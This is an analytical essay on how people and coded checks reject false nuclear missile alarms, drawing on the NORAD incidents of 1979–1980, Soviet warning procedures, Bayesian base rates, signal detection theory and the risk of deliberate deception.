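# Human and automated judgment in rejecting false military alarms

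## How a warning signal becomes a military decision

A missile warning system is a network of sensors, computers and command posts that warns a government of an attack while there is still time to act. The United States and the Soviet Union built the largest ones during the Cold War, and both systems produced false alarms. Computers at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian air defence command, issued false warnings in 1979 and 1980. A Soviet satellite system did the same in 1983, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket set off an alarm in Russia. Nobody fired a missile in response. Popular accounts credit people who did not believe the machines' reports. Whether those people deserve the credit, or whether rules and software would have stopped the alarms anyway, matters when deciding how much of the work of rejecting false warnings to leave to people and how much to write into code.

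A trigger is any signal or report that would start a military response if people believed it. A trigger that reports an attack when there is none is a false alarm. The opposite error is a miss, a real attack that the system does not report or that people do not believe. The two errors trade off, because a sensor sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect many other things. US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, accepts this trade-off in a 2011 instruction obtained by Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, Hayes (2026) explains that the command treats the rate of false reports as adjustable but never zero. It demands unambiguous warning of missiles aimed at North America. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, which arrive very quickly, commanders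 accept more false reports in exchange for speed. In peacetime, an operator on the network that warns of these short-range missiles must take two separate actions to release a warning. In a crisis, the site commander may cut this to one.

### The American chain in 1980

A signal passes through six stages on its way to a military response. A sensor detects something, computers process the data, a display shows the result, people assess it, commanders take protective steps, and a political leader decides whether to use force. A person or a program can stop a false alarm at any of these stages. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how this process worked in the United States.

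The first warning came from infrared satellites, which detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch. The system then compared that heat signature with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. This comparison is a coded plausibility check, a test written into software in advance that a trigger must pass before anyone treats it as real. Many false triggers passed because other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, and the designers kept the satellites sensitive to avoid missing a launch.

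Ground radars should then have detected a real missile within minutes. Pave Paws radars scanned for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts, and the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, with sites in Alaska, Greenland and Britain, scanned for intercontinental missiles. Radar tracks solid objects, so it would not detect a harmless patch of heat. The American military calls corroboration between sensors that work on different physical principles "dual phenomenology". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer said the working rule was that no significant action would be taken until a source other than the satellites had verified the sighting, unless a single source provided early and substantial evidence.

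The data went to four command posts. NORAD's post, under Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, judged whether an attack was under way. Strategic Air Command (SAC), in Nebraska, controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon supported the president and the defence secretary, and the fourth post, in Maryland, was its alternate. The satellites and Pave Paws fed all four posts directly. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so a duty officer at SAC could compare two separately computed pictures of a submarine attack. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, so the other posts had only NORAD's analysis of that data.

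When a detection looked threatening or ambiguous, the posts conferred through a formal three-level procedure. Hart and Goldwater reported the number of conferences at each level for the eighteen months to June 1980.

| Conference | Who took part | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers at the command posts | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers, with NORAD's commander making the judgment | 78 | 69 |
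| Threat assessment | Also senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | Also the president | 0 | 0 |

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. Whether or not that one is counted, people at the lowest level rejected nearly every signal. They held about four display conferences a day in 1979 and about twelve a day in the first half of 1980, so rejecting a signal was a routine part of a shift. Moving beyond a threat assessment conference also depended on NORAD's judgment. In the late 1970s, a NORAD assessment of "medium" or "high" during one moved the call straight to a missile attack conference.

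The whole procedure had to fit into about thirty minutes for an intercontinental missile, and less for one launched from a submarine. In October 1979, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine missile off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he wrote that the call made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

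### The Soviet chain

In the Soviet Union, a warning passed through more levels of command before reaching the top. The satellite command centre reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which added its own assessment and forwarded the report to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces. That centre would pass any warning to the General Staff, which ran the armed forces day to day. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) reconstructs this chain mostly from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews, because almost no documents are available.

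Officers at these posts could confirm an alarm or call it off, but some alarms probably went up the chain without their decision. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes a threshold number of attack indications above which the signal might go to the highest levels automatically. The American exception for substantial single-source evidence had a similar effect. In both countries a large apparent attack could get further without confirmation than a small one, so anyone faking an attack would have reason to make it look large.

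If the General Staff's duty officer considered the alarm valid, he would set up a call with the national leadership. Podvig believes that this call had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a preliminary command, which connected the links of the Soviet command system so that a launch order could pass. In peacetime the system was physically incapable of executing such an order. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come as nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even after an explosion, the leaders could choose not to respond. The preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if that post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's main post were gone.

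The 2001 chapter describes a further safeguard built into the system. No launch order could go out until the warning system had transmitted a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, leaders would have needed that signal generated by hand, which required both the defence minister and the supreme commander. The safeguard restrains a leader who wants to launch without an alarm, but its protection against a false alarm depends on how reliable the signal is. The signal normally required radars to confirm what the satellites had detected, but it could also rest on radar data alone.

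Sources disagree about whether the Soviet Union practised launch on warning, launching missiles on sensor reports alone, before any weapon has exploded. *Strategic Command and Control*, an undated page from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the whole Soviet command system as built on that principle, and the 2001 chapter treats it as a main option. Podvig now holds that Soviet planners considered it but chose to retaliate only after absorbing an attack. Geography was one reason, because without radars stationed far forward, the leaders would have had too little time to decide. His later account is probably more reliable because it draws on testimony that appeared after the 2001 chapter, though he grants that the system could technically have launched on warning.

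Under launch on warning, a person or an automated system has to reject a false alarm within minutes. A government that waits for explosions learns that the alarm was false when none occur, and needs no special insight from anyone on duty. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use on "reliable data" of a ballistic missile launch, and a 2024 revision added mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that the underlying procedures have changed. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) summarises the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair's view that US safeguards, such as confirming an attack, weakened once a "launch under attack" option entered the country's war plans in the late 1970s. Dvorkin (2015), in *Stabilizing Decisions*, urged the American and Russian presidents to give up launch on warning jointly and to stop rehearsing it.

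### Steps that commanders can take back

Much of what happens after an alarm can be reversed. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the threat assessment conference began, and the president's airborne command post started to roll as the conference opened. Five minutes later the officers had established that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East, and the conference ended.

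Crews can start bomber engines on a warning and shut them down again if it proves false. If the attack is real, the aircraft have only a few minutes to get away. Hart and Goldwater therefore called the step prudent even when the alarm behind it was false, and distinguished it from any "irrevocable reaction". It makes sense to start engines on weak evidence but to require much stronger evidence before firing a ballistic missile, which is irrevocable. A system that reacts to a false alarm has therefore not necessarily accepted it as grounds for an irreversible step.

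The distinction is less clear when the other side is watching. After the 1980 alerts, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might see American forces getting ready and raise their own alert in response. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as the American ones. Soviet observers would have been correct that engines were running in Nebraska. A false alarm in one country can therefore lead to an accurate and worrying observation in another, and shutting the engines down does not undo whatever the observer has already done.

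### Faults, innocent events and deception

False triggers have three sources: failed components, test data that leak into the live system, and real detections of something harmless, such as the falling rocket body of October 1979. In the first two cases, there is no real event behind the report. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that their computers and communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, though nobody kept records of this before June 1980. GAO considered the equipment and test-data failures preventable, but it expected mistaken detections to recur because no system can cover all exceptions.

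The remaining source is deliberate deception. A provocateur, often a third party, wants others to believe a false trigger so that they fight. The faulty chip that caused the June 1980 alarms inserted the digit 2 at random in the fields for the number of missiles. Command posts therefore received different totals with no logical pattern, which officers gave as one reason for dismissing them. Suppose a third country had instead broken into the line between NORAD and the other command posts. It would have sent every post the same total, increased that total as in a real attack, and chosen a week when Washington already feared a war. The direct feeds from the satellites and Pave Paws would still have shown nothing, so the intruder would also have needed to corrupt those feeds or explain why they showed nothing.

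Nobody designs faults and innocent events to deceive, and many of the false alarms they cause can be recognized because something looks wrong. An officer with a long record of rejecting them has shown skill at noticing incoherence, which a competent deceiver works to remove. Some of that skill may carry over to deception, but a good record against accidents does not establish that it does. Software can have a similar limitation. After the 1980 failures, NORAD added a redundancy check, a calculation that detects messages garbled in transmission. It would not detect a well-formed false message entered before the check was computed.

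A deceiver can also try to make the defender miss a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who handled the June errors so well could have coped with a real attack that came just after a run of erroneous data, but they left the question open.

### What would count as an answer

Whether people or coded checks are better at rejecting false triggers is disputed, and so is which of them a provocateur could fool more easily. The one that is better at rejecting false triggers could also be the easier one to fool.

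A fair comparison of human and automated judgment needs two error rates for each: how often it accepts false alarms and how often it misses real attacks. People and software must also face the same signals under the same time limit. Counting rejected false alarms is not enough, because an officer or a program that rejected every alarm would have a perfect record in all the famous cases. None of the nuclear cases involved an attack, so evidence about misses has to come from conventional war, experiments and other fields where people and programs judge faulty data.

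Human judgment also cannot be credited with every false alarm that a person rejects. A duty officer who rejects an alarm because the radars show nothing is applying a rule that a program could apply just as well. The case for human judgment rests on false alarms that a person rejected but a reasonable rule, written beforehand, would have accepted. False alarms that a person accepted but such a rule would have rejected support automation instead.

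To judge how well an officer or a program resists a provocateur, it is useful to have evidence from false signals made by someone who has studied the officer's expectations or the program's rules. That evidence should include how much effort each deception took and how far it got along the chain from warning to decision, because tricking a base into starting its engines is a much smaller success than tricking a government into a launch.

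## When it is rational to disbelieve an alarm

Anyone who rejects an alarm has judged that something other than an attack probably explains the signal. Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic behind that judgment, and it needs two quantities. The base rate is how likely a real attack is before anyone takes the alarm into account. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if an attack is under way than if it is not. The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of one in five becomes odds of 1 to 4:

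odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

Suppose, for illustration, that in peacetime the chance of an attack being under way in any given half-hour is one in a million. A satellite system reports nearly every real attack and gives a false report in one of every 10,000 half-hours without an attack, so its likelihood ratio is about 10,000. When it reports an attack, the odds of a real one rise from 1 to a million to 1 to 100, a probability of about 1%. About 99 in 100 of its peacetime alarms are therefore false, even though the system is very good. If the base rate in a crisis is one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same system raises the odds to about 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

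These figures are plausible. A year has about 17,500 half-hours, so the satellites would give nearly two false reports a year, close to the two or three that NORAD spokesmen attributed to their own equipment. A base rate of one in a million would mean an attack about every 57 years. A lower peacetime rate would give even more reason to disbelieve the alarm.

A program that examines only the signal cannot tell these two situations apart unless someone supplies the base rate. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct under one base rate into the correct probability under another. The formula assumes that nothing else has changed, which is doubtful in a crisis, when extra flights, exercises and jamming may make harmless signals more common too.

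### What a second sensor adds

Now suppose a radar that should also have detected the attack shows nothing. If the radar would miss one real attack in a hundred and almost always shows nothing when there is no attack, this result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.01. Multiplying the crisis odds of 10 to 1 by this ratio gives odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9% probability of an attack.

| Base rate | Chance of attack after the alarm | After the alarm and a silent radar |
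|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 (peacetime example) | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 (crisis example) | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 50% |

The ratios multiply only if the sensors fail independently. When there is no attack, a false report from one must not make a false report from the other more likely, and the same must hold for their failures to detect a real attack. Suppose instead that both sensors report to the command post through one computer, and that a fault in it produces false reports from both. Multiplying 10,000 by 10,000 would turn a base rate of one in a million into a 99% chance of attack, but the second report adds no information, so the chance is still the 1% that one report gives.

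This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault or deception corrupts several supposedly independent sources at once. If a tenth of the satellites' false reports come from faults that also produce a false radar report, a confirming radar report has a likelihood ratio of about 10, not 10,000. Elkan notes that programs that assume independence tend to compute probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Voting among redundant sensors, which aircraft computers use, is also reliable only to the extent that the sensors fail independently. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) handles dependent sources by treating them as a single source.

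A radar's failure to report missiles is evidence against an attack only if the radar is working. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in a supplement to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, quote Bruce Blair on NORAD's worry that saboteurs might cause an unexplained sensor outage. In a nuclear crisis, an outage could therefore count as a sign of attack.

Silence can also be evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstruct the ten days before Pearl Harbor, when American stations intercepted no radio signals from the Japanese carriers. Intelligence analysts reported no indications of movement, and the Office of Naval Intelligence concluded that the carriers were still in home waters. But the Americans also expected silence from a fleet approaching Hawaii, and heavy radio traffic from carriers near Japan's island bases in the central Pacific. When Blum and Paté-Cornell update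 on each half-day of silence, their estimate of the chance of an attack on Oahu within a week keeps rising, though it reaches only 2.5% by 6 December.

### How probable an attack must be

Whether 2.5% is enough to act on depends on the action. Let C(false alarm) be the extra cost of acting when there is no attack, and C(miss) the extra cost of not acting when there is one. If the probability of attack is P, acting carries an expected cost of (1 − P) × C(false alarm), and holding back carries P × C(miss). Acting is better only if

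P > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Elkan derives this threshold for computer classifiers. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces a medical version to Pauker and Kassirer, under which doctors should treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + benefit/harm). Under either version, it can be right to act on the less probable explanation. In Elkan's example, a bank refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

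If needlessly starting bomber engines, as American crews did in 1980, does a thousandth of the harm that losing the bombers would, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the peacetime alarm in the example, at 1%, is well above it. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December 1941, when the probability of attack was still too small to be visible on their chart. They assumed that an alert would do one hundred-thousandth of the harm of a successful strike. They say that no document supports their values and that the exercise is illustrative, so it shows how an alert that does little harm can be worthwhile at a tiny probability, but not what the admirals should have done.

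Launching missiles is different because it would not stop the incoming warheads, so C(miss) is only what a government gains by firing at once instead of retaliating later with whatever survives. If its submarines would survive, that gain may be modest, while a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. Someone who considers a mistaken launch 99 times as bad as a missed chance to launch needs a 99% probability of attack, and would reject even the crisis alarm at 91%. Someone who considers them equally bad needs only 50%, and would launch on the crisis alarm unless the silent radar brought the estimate below that. Much of the argument over launch on warning is about this ratio. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté‐Cornell and Neu, 1985) proposed a method for computing the risks of an accidental strike and of an inability to respond under four policies, ranging from launch on warning to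 waiting for impact.

### Accuracy and willingness to say yes

An officer can reject many false alarms because she is good at recognizing them or because she rarely believes any alarm. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. *Beyond detection rate* describes the standard picture, in which the evidence on each occasion falls on a single scale. Real signals tend to produce more evidence than noise does, but the two distributions overlap. The observer says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

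Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two distributions, and it measures the ability to tell signals apart. The criterion, c, measures willingness to say yes, with higher values meaning more reluctance. If H is the share of real attacks that the observer accepts, F is the share of false triggers accepted, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

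An officer who would accept 84% of real attacks and 16% of false triggers has the same d′, 2, as one who would accept 50% and about 2%. They are equally good at telling attacks from false triggers, but the second is harder to convince. In a career without a real attack, the second officer would look like a much better judge.

Someone who disbelieved every alarm would reject all the false ones, just as a checker that flagged everything would catch every error. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) therefore holds the false-alarm rate fixed in its results. It models human skill and an automated checker as two contributions to the precision of the same evidence.

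A coded plausibility check also has a d′ and a criterion, and its designers can choose both. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes an experiment with two alarms for spotting faulty products, one with a d′ of 2.6 and the other with 1.05, both set to a neutral criterion. Half the products were faulty, and the better alarm's warnings were right 90% of the time. If the same alarm were used to detect something with a base rate of one in a million, only about one warning in 110,000 would be right. Designers who want fewer false acceptances can raise the criterion by changing a line of code, but this also causes more misses. To improve d′, they need better sensors or a better way of combining the data.

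People's criteria shift more easily, sometimes unintentionally. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, an experiment on finding rare targets, participants who received negative feedback raised more false alarms than a control group, with no significant difference in d′. A machine's advice can have a similar effect. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who received a recommendation from an AI system required less evidence before deciding, although they were about as accurate overall as people who used a different design.

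Software's criterion can also change. *Represented but misread* (2026) separately measures the sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) of language models that judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text. The experimenters told the models that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from AI, which should shift the criterion without changing sensitivity.

Signal detection theory classifies every event as either signal or noise, but some events belong partly to both categories. A missile fired in an exercise, for example, is a real launch but not an attack. In *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) extend the theory's measures to such events. They intend the extension for people, machines and combinations of the two.

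### Deception as a third hypothesis

So far the alarm has had two possible explanations, an attack or an accident. A third is that someone faked the signal to provoke a response. Engineers can estimate from records how often faults produce a particular signal, but a deceiver will choose one that the target finds convincing. The fault rate is then no longer enough to estimate how probable that signal is without an attack.

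In the crisis example, the possibility of deception lowers the probability of a real attack after an alarm from 91% to just under 48%, if a provocateur is as likely to be faking an attack as the enemy is to be launching one (one in a thousand each) and can reproduce the signal perfectly. Deception is then as likely as a real attack, and accidents account for the remaining probability.

Reducing accidental false reports helps little when the provocateur may have faked the attack. If engineers cut the rate of such reports tenfold, the chance of attack after an alarm rises only from 48% to 50% with the provocateur, compared with a rise from 91% to 99% in a world without deceivers. A second sensor helps a great deal if the provocateur cannot reach it, because a radar that detects nothing brings the chance of attack below 1%. If the provocateur has also corrupted the radar so that it confirms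 the attack, a real attack and a deception remain about equally likely, because agreement between the sensors rules out only an accident.

Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, formalised this structure, treating honest error and deliberate deceit as separate causes of a report, and tested whether people can reason with it. They told 180 people in Britain that a suspect had a 10% chance of being a mob's hitman. Two normally reliable inspectors would report on him, but there was a 10% chance that both worked for the mob and always lied. If both inspectors said he was the hitman, the probability of deceit should have risen from 10% to about 52%, because honest inspectors would seldom agree on something so unlikely. Participants raised their estimates too little. When both inspectors said he was not the hitman, as expected, participants should have become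 less suspicious of them, but they became more suspicious.

Participants also missed that two inspectors who contradicted each other logically could not both be liars who knew the truth. They still put the chance of deceit at about 25% on average. Reports from independent witnesses improved their reasoning. The participants were members of the public answering an online questionnaire, and trained officers may do better. A program with the right formula would get the arithmetic right, but only if its designers had included deceit among the explanations and given it a probability.

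*Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) models an attacker who can distort the data whether or not the event is real, so both of the defender's error rates depend on what the attacker does. The defender can limit false alarms under the worst distortion the attacker could manage, but must then accept more misses. If the attacker can distort the data enough, no rule can make both kinds of error shrink rapidly as observations accumulate. The model assumes a known limit on the distortion, which a warning system would have to estimate from how many of its sensors and communication links an intruder could reach.

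A deceiver can also take advantage of how likely a watch officer thinks an attack is, without tampering with the sensors. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes how an enemy planning a real strike could exploit an officer's belief that one is unlikely, for instance by suggesting that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Someone trying to provoke a response to a false alarm could instead wait for a crisis, when officers would think an attack more likely.

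### The objection that nobody knows the base rate

All these calculations start from a prior probability of attack, which nobody can measure. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, which applies likelihood ratios to military deterrence, notes that the test can't be used without this prior. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* says that limited evidence may leave the figures "fuzzy".

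The absence of a nuclear attack since 1945 is weak evidence about the yearly chance of one. If that chance had been 1%, the probability of eighty years without an attack would have been about 45%. If it had been 0.1%, the probability would have been 92%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2013) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years above 50%, but that total includes retaliation against an imaginary attack, which is a consequence of false alarms and not part of the base rate of real attacks. By contrast, *When the world's at stake*, published by War on the Rocks, describes the risk of a surprise nuclear attack as probably not significant.

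One way round the problem, called the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to set a maximum false-alarm rate and then miss as few attacks as possible within it. *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (2019) uses this approach to analyse a defender who does not know how probable an attacker is. But somebody still has to choose the maximum, and that choice fixes how strong a signal must be before the system accepts it. Suppose a rule accepts any signal with a likelihood ratio of at least 10,000. That rule makes sense only if the base rate is at least about one in 10,000 when a mistaken response and a missed attack are equally harmful, or at least about one in 100 when a mistaken response is 99 times as harmful.

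Anyone who sets a rule for rejecting alarms assumes a base rate of real attacks, even if they refuse to state it. Others can't work out that base rate from the rule alone, because the rule also depends on how harmful each kind of error would be, and two people can defend the same rule with quite different beliefs about each. The same applies to an officer who relies on a hunch, since the officer also has some threshold for believing an alarm.

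Uncertainty about the base rate does the most harm when tension is high, which is also when a provocateur would have the most reason to act. In peacetime, a base rate ten times higher than the one in the example would still leave only a 9% chance of attack after the alarm, far too low to justify a launch under most views of the harms involved. In a crisis, raising the base rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 raises that chance from 50% to 99%.

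NORAD's procedure contained an assumption of this kind. In Blair's account, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive indications from any two justified a high-confidence assessment. In a crisis, intelligence already provided one, so a single false alarm from a sensor could be enough. The probability in the worked example rises similarly, from 1% to 91%, when the base rate rises. But the rule as Blair describes it counted only positive indications, so a radar that detected nothing, which cuts the 91% to 9% in the example, would not have lowered NORAD's assessment.

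## The NORAD false warnings of 1979 and 1980

The officers on duty in 1979 and 1980 disbelieved the false warnings mainly because of sensors that detected nothing. NORAD's rule, as Blair described it, gave such sensors no weight.

On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon raised a false alarm. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off the coast. Procedure technically required the duty officer at the Pentagon to open a higher-level call, known as NUCFLASH, which would have brought in the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact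 was passing. That was the right decision, though both reasons could have been written into the procedure beforehand.

Odom added that another radar had reported an object with high confidence a few weeks earlier. The report was accurate, but the object was falling space debris.

### 9 November 1979

Five weeks after the Oregon alarm, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display, and the system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation, mostly in a memo by Harold Brown, the defence secretary. Brown wrote that the staff at Cheyenne Mountain could not immediately tell that the attack was false, and they began the procedures for a mass raid. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

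Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack would not have produced, and NORAD staff began to notice them at about the same time. The satellites and their data links were working normally but had produced nothing to match the launches on the display. The radars were also working and had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles that the display showed on their way. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, the conference judged the warning spurious, and nobody convened a missile attack conference.

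Other accounts give different times. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that test data entered the live system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Brown may have measured the time to the conference's conclusion, and the Foundation may have measured the time to NORAD's formal statement. According to a National Security Archive heading, the screens showed 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack *was* under way. The claim about NORAD's conclusion contradicts both other accounts and is probably an error.

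The alarm also caused ten fighters and the president's airborne command post to take off, though the president was not aboard. Brown listed these launches among the things that had gone wrong and said that officials were revising the procedures for them. He assured Carter that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that launch crews for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. This is compatible with Brown's statement if the crews' alert status stayed the same.

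Nobody has fully explained how the simulation reached the live display. Press reports at the time blamed a staff member who had loaded the wrong tape, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that version. The National Security Archive calls it a distortion and says NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, which somehow crossed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced, and in March 1980 he still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

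Brown's memo left some readers unsatisfied. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, a collection of government documents, records that Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation "an unbelievable fuzzy-ball". Carter wrote on the memo that the error "should have been reported to me immediately". The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had made a similar complaint, that the world could come to the brink without the president's knowledge, in a message that Vance (1979), the secretary of state, passed to Carter. Duty officers had dismissed the warning before it reached Carter, as they were supposed to, but this meant that the people responsible for the forces learned of the alarm afterwards.

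Brown found the episode reassuring and praised "a system design that places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". The design mattered at least as much as the judgment, because the officers at SAC and the Pentagon could override NORAD's display only by looking at sensor data that reached them on a separate path. But Marshal Shulman, who advised Vance on Soviet policy, wrote in a State Department (1979) memo that such false alerts were not rare and that he was disturbed by "a complacency" about handling them.

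The sensors had detected nothing, which was reason enough for officers to doubt the warnings. The Union of Concerned Scientists suggests that low tension between the superpowers made them sceptical from the start. That is possible, but the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult by then.

### The call at three in the morning

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later ran the CIA, and is quoted in full by the National Security Archive. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 incoming Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He told Odom to confirm the launch and the targets, and to make sure SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was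 convinced that the United States had to hit back. He did not wake his wife because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, Odom called a third time to report that the other warning systems showed no launches.

The 3 a.m. call in Gates's story fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 better than that of 9 November 1979. The Archive dates the call to the 1979 alarm because Gates blames exercise tapes, but Forden puts the start of that alarm shortly before nine in the morning, which rules out a call at three. The 1980 alarm began just before 2:30 a.m. Washington time, and Odom listened in on that night's conference, which he described as "eerie". The false displays that night showed 200 missiles and then 2,020, close to the numbers in the story. Gates was retelling someone else's memory many years later and may have merged the two incidents.

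Whichever night it was, Brzezinski is the only senior official in these accounts who reportedly believed an alarm. He was far from the sensors and knew only what Odom told him by telephone. After the Oregon alarm, Odom had remarked that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but with only "uncertain data" to go on. Involving more senior people would not have improved the evidence, and it would have given the decision to people who could not check that evidence themselves.

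### Two failed tests and a real launch

Brown told Carter in November that the chance of a recurrence had been eliminated, because nobody would in future connect the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. Four months later, test data entered the system as real on two consecutive days, by other routes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both incidents. On 5 March, during trials of a new Pave Paws radar site, a computer processed one simulated target as real. On 6 March, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly during a test, and simulated data went out as genuine.

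NORAD convened a display conference each time, and no forces reacted. Officers recognised both errors at once because a general was supervising each test. Everyone on the network had also received 72 hours' notice of the second test and was already on a shared voice line. The habit of announcing tests made the test data easy to dismiss, although the ban on unannounced connections had failed to keep it out.

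The Kuril Islands launches came nine days after the second of these errors. Odom counted two missiles, and Hart and Goldwater counted four. Odom thought the duty officers, who quickly sorted out the anomalies on their displays, might have avoided a threat assessment conference, but after listening to the call he considered the conference prudent. The officers could not have dismissed this alarm by comparing it with the sensor data, because the sensors had detected actual launches. They had to wait until they could tell where the missiles would land.

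### The faulty circuit

The alarms of May and June 1980 began in the equipment that carried NORAD's conclusions to the other command posts. To check that the lines were open, NORAD sent a continuous message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled this message, and a faulty 46-cent chip in it changed some of the zeros to 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never displayed a false missile, and NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts.

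The first sign came on 28 May. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command centre in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. Nobody ordered an alert, and NORAD opened a technical investigation.

The alarm on 3 June lasted 33 minutes. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the sequence of events from the declassified documents. The times are in Washington time.

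| Time | False displays | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 02:25 | SAC: 2 submarine missiles, then 200 | |
| 02:27 | | SAC sends bomber and tanker crews to start engines |
| 02:28–02:29 | SAC's display clears | NORAD reports all clear; SAC stops engines but keeps crews aboard |
| 02:31 | SAC: 2,020 intercontinental missiles | |
| 02:37 | Pentagon: 200 submarine missiles | |
| 02:39 | Soon afterwards, 220 intercontinental missiles, all already landed | Pentagon convenes a display conference |
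| 02:40 | | NORAD assesses the information as false |
| 02:49 | | Pentagon upgrades to a threat assessment conference |
| 02:51 | | Pacific Command launches its airborne command post |
| 02:54 | | NORAD formally reports that there is no attack |
| 02:57–02:58 | | The conference ends, then SAC's alert |

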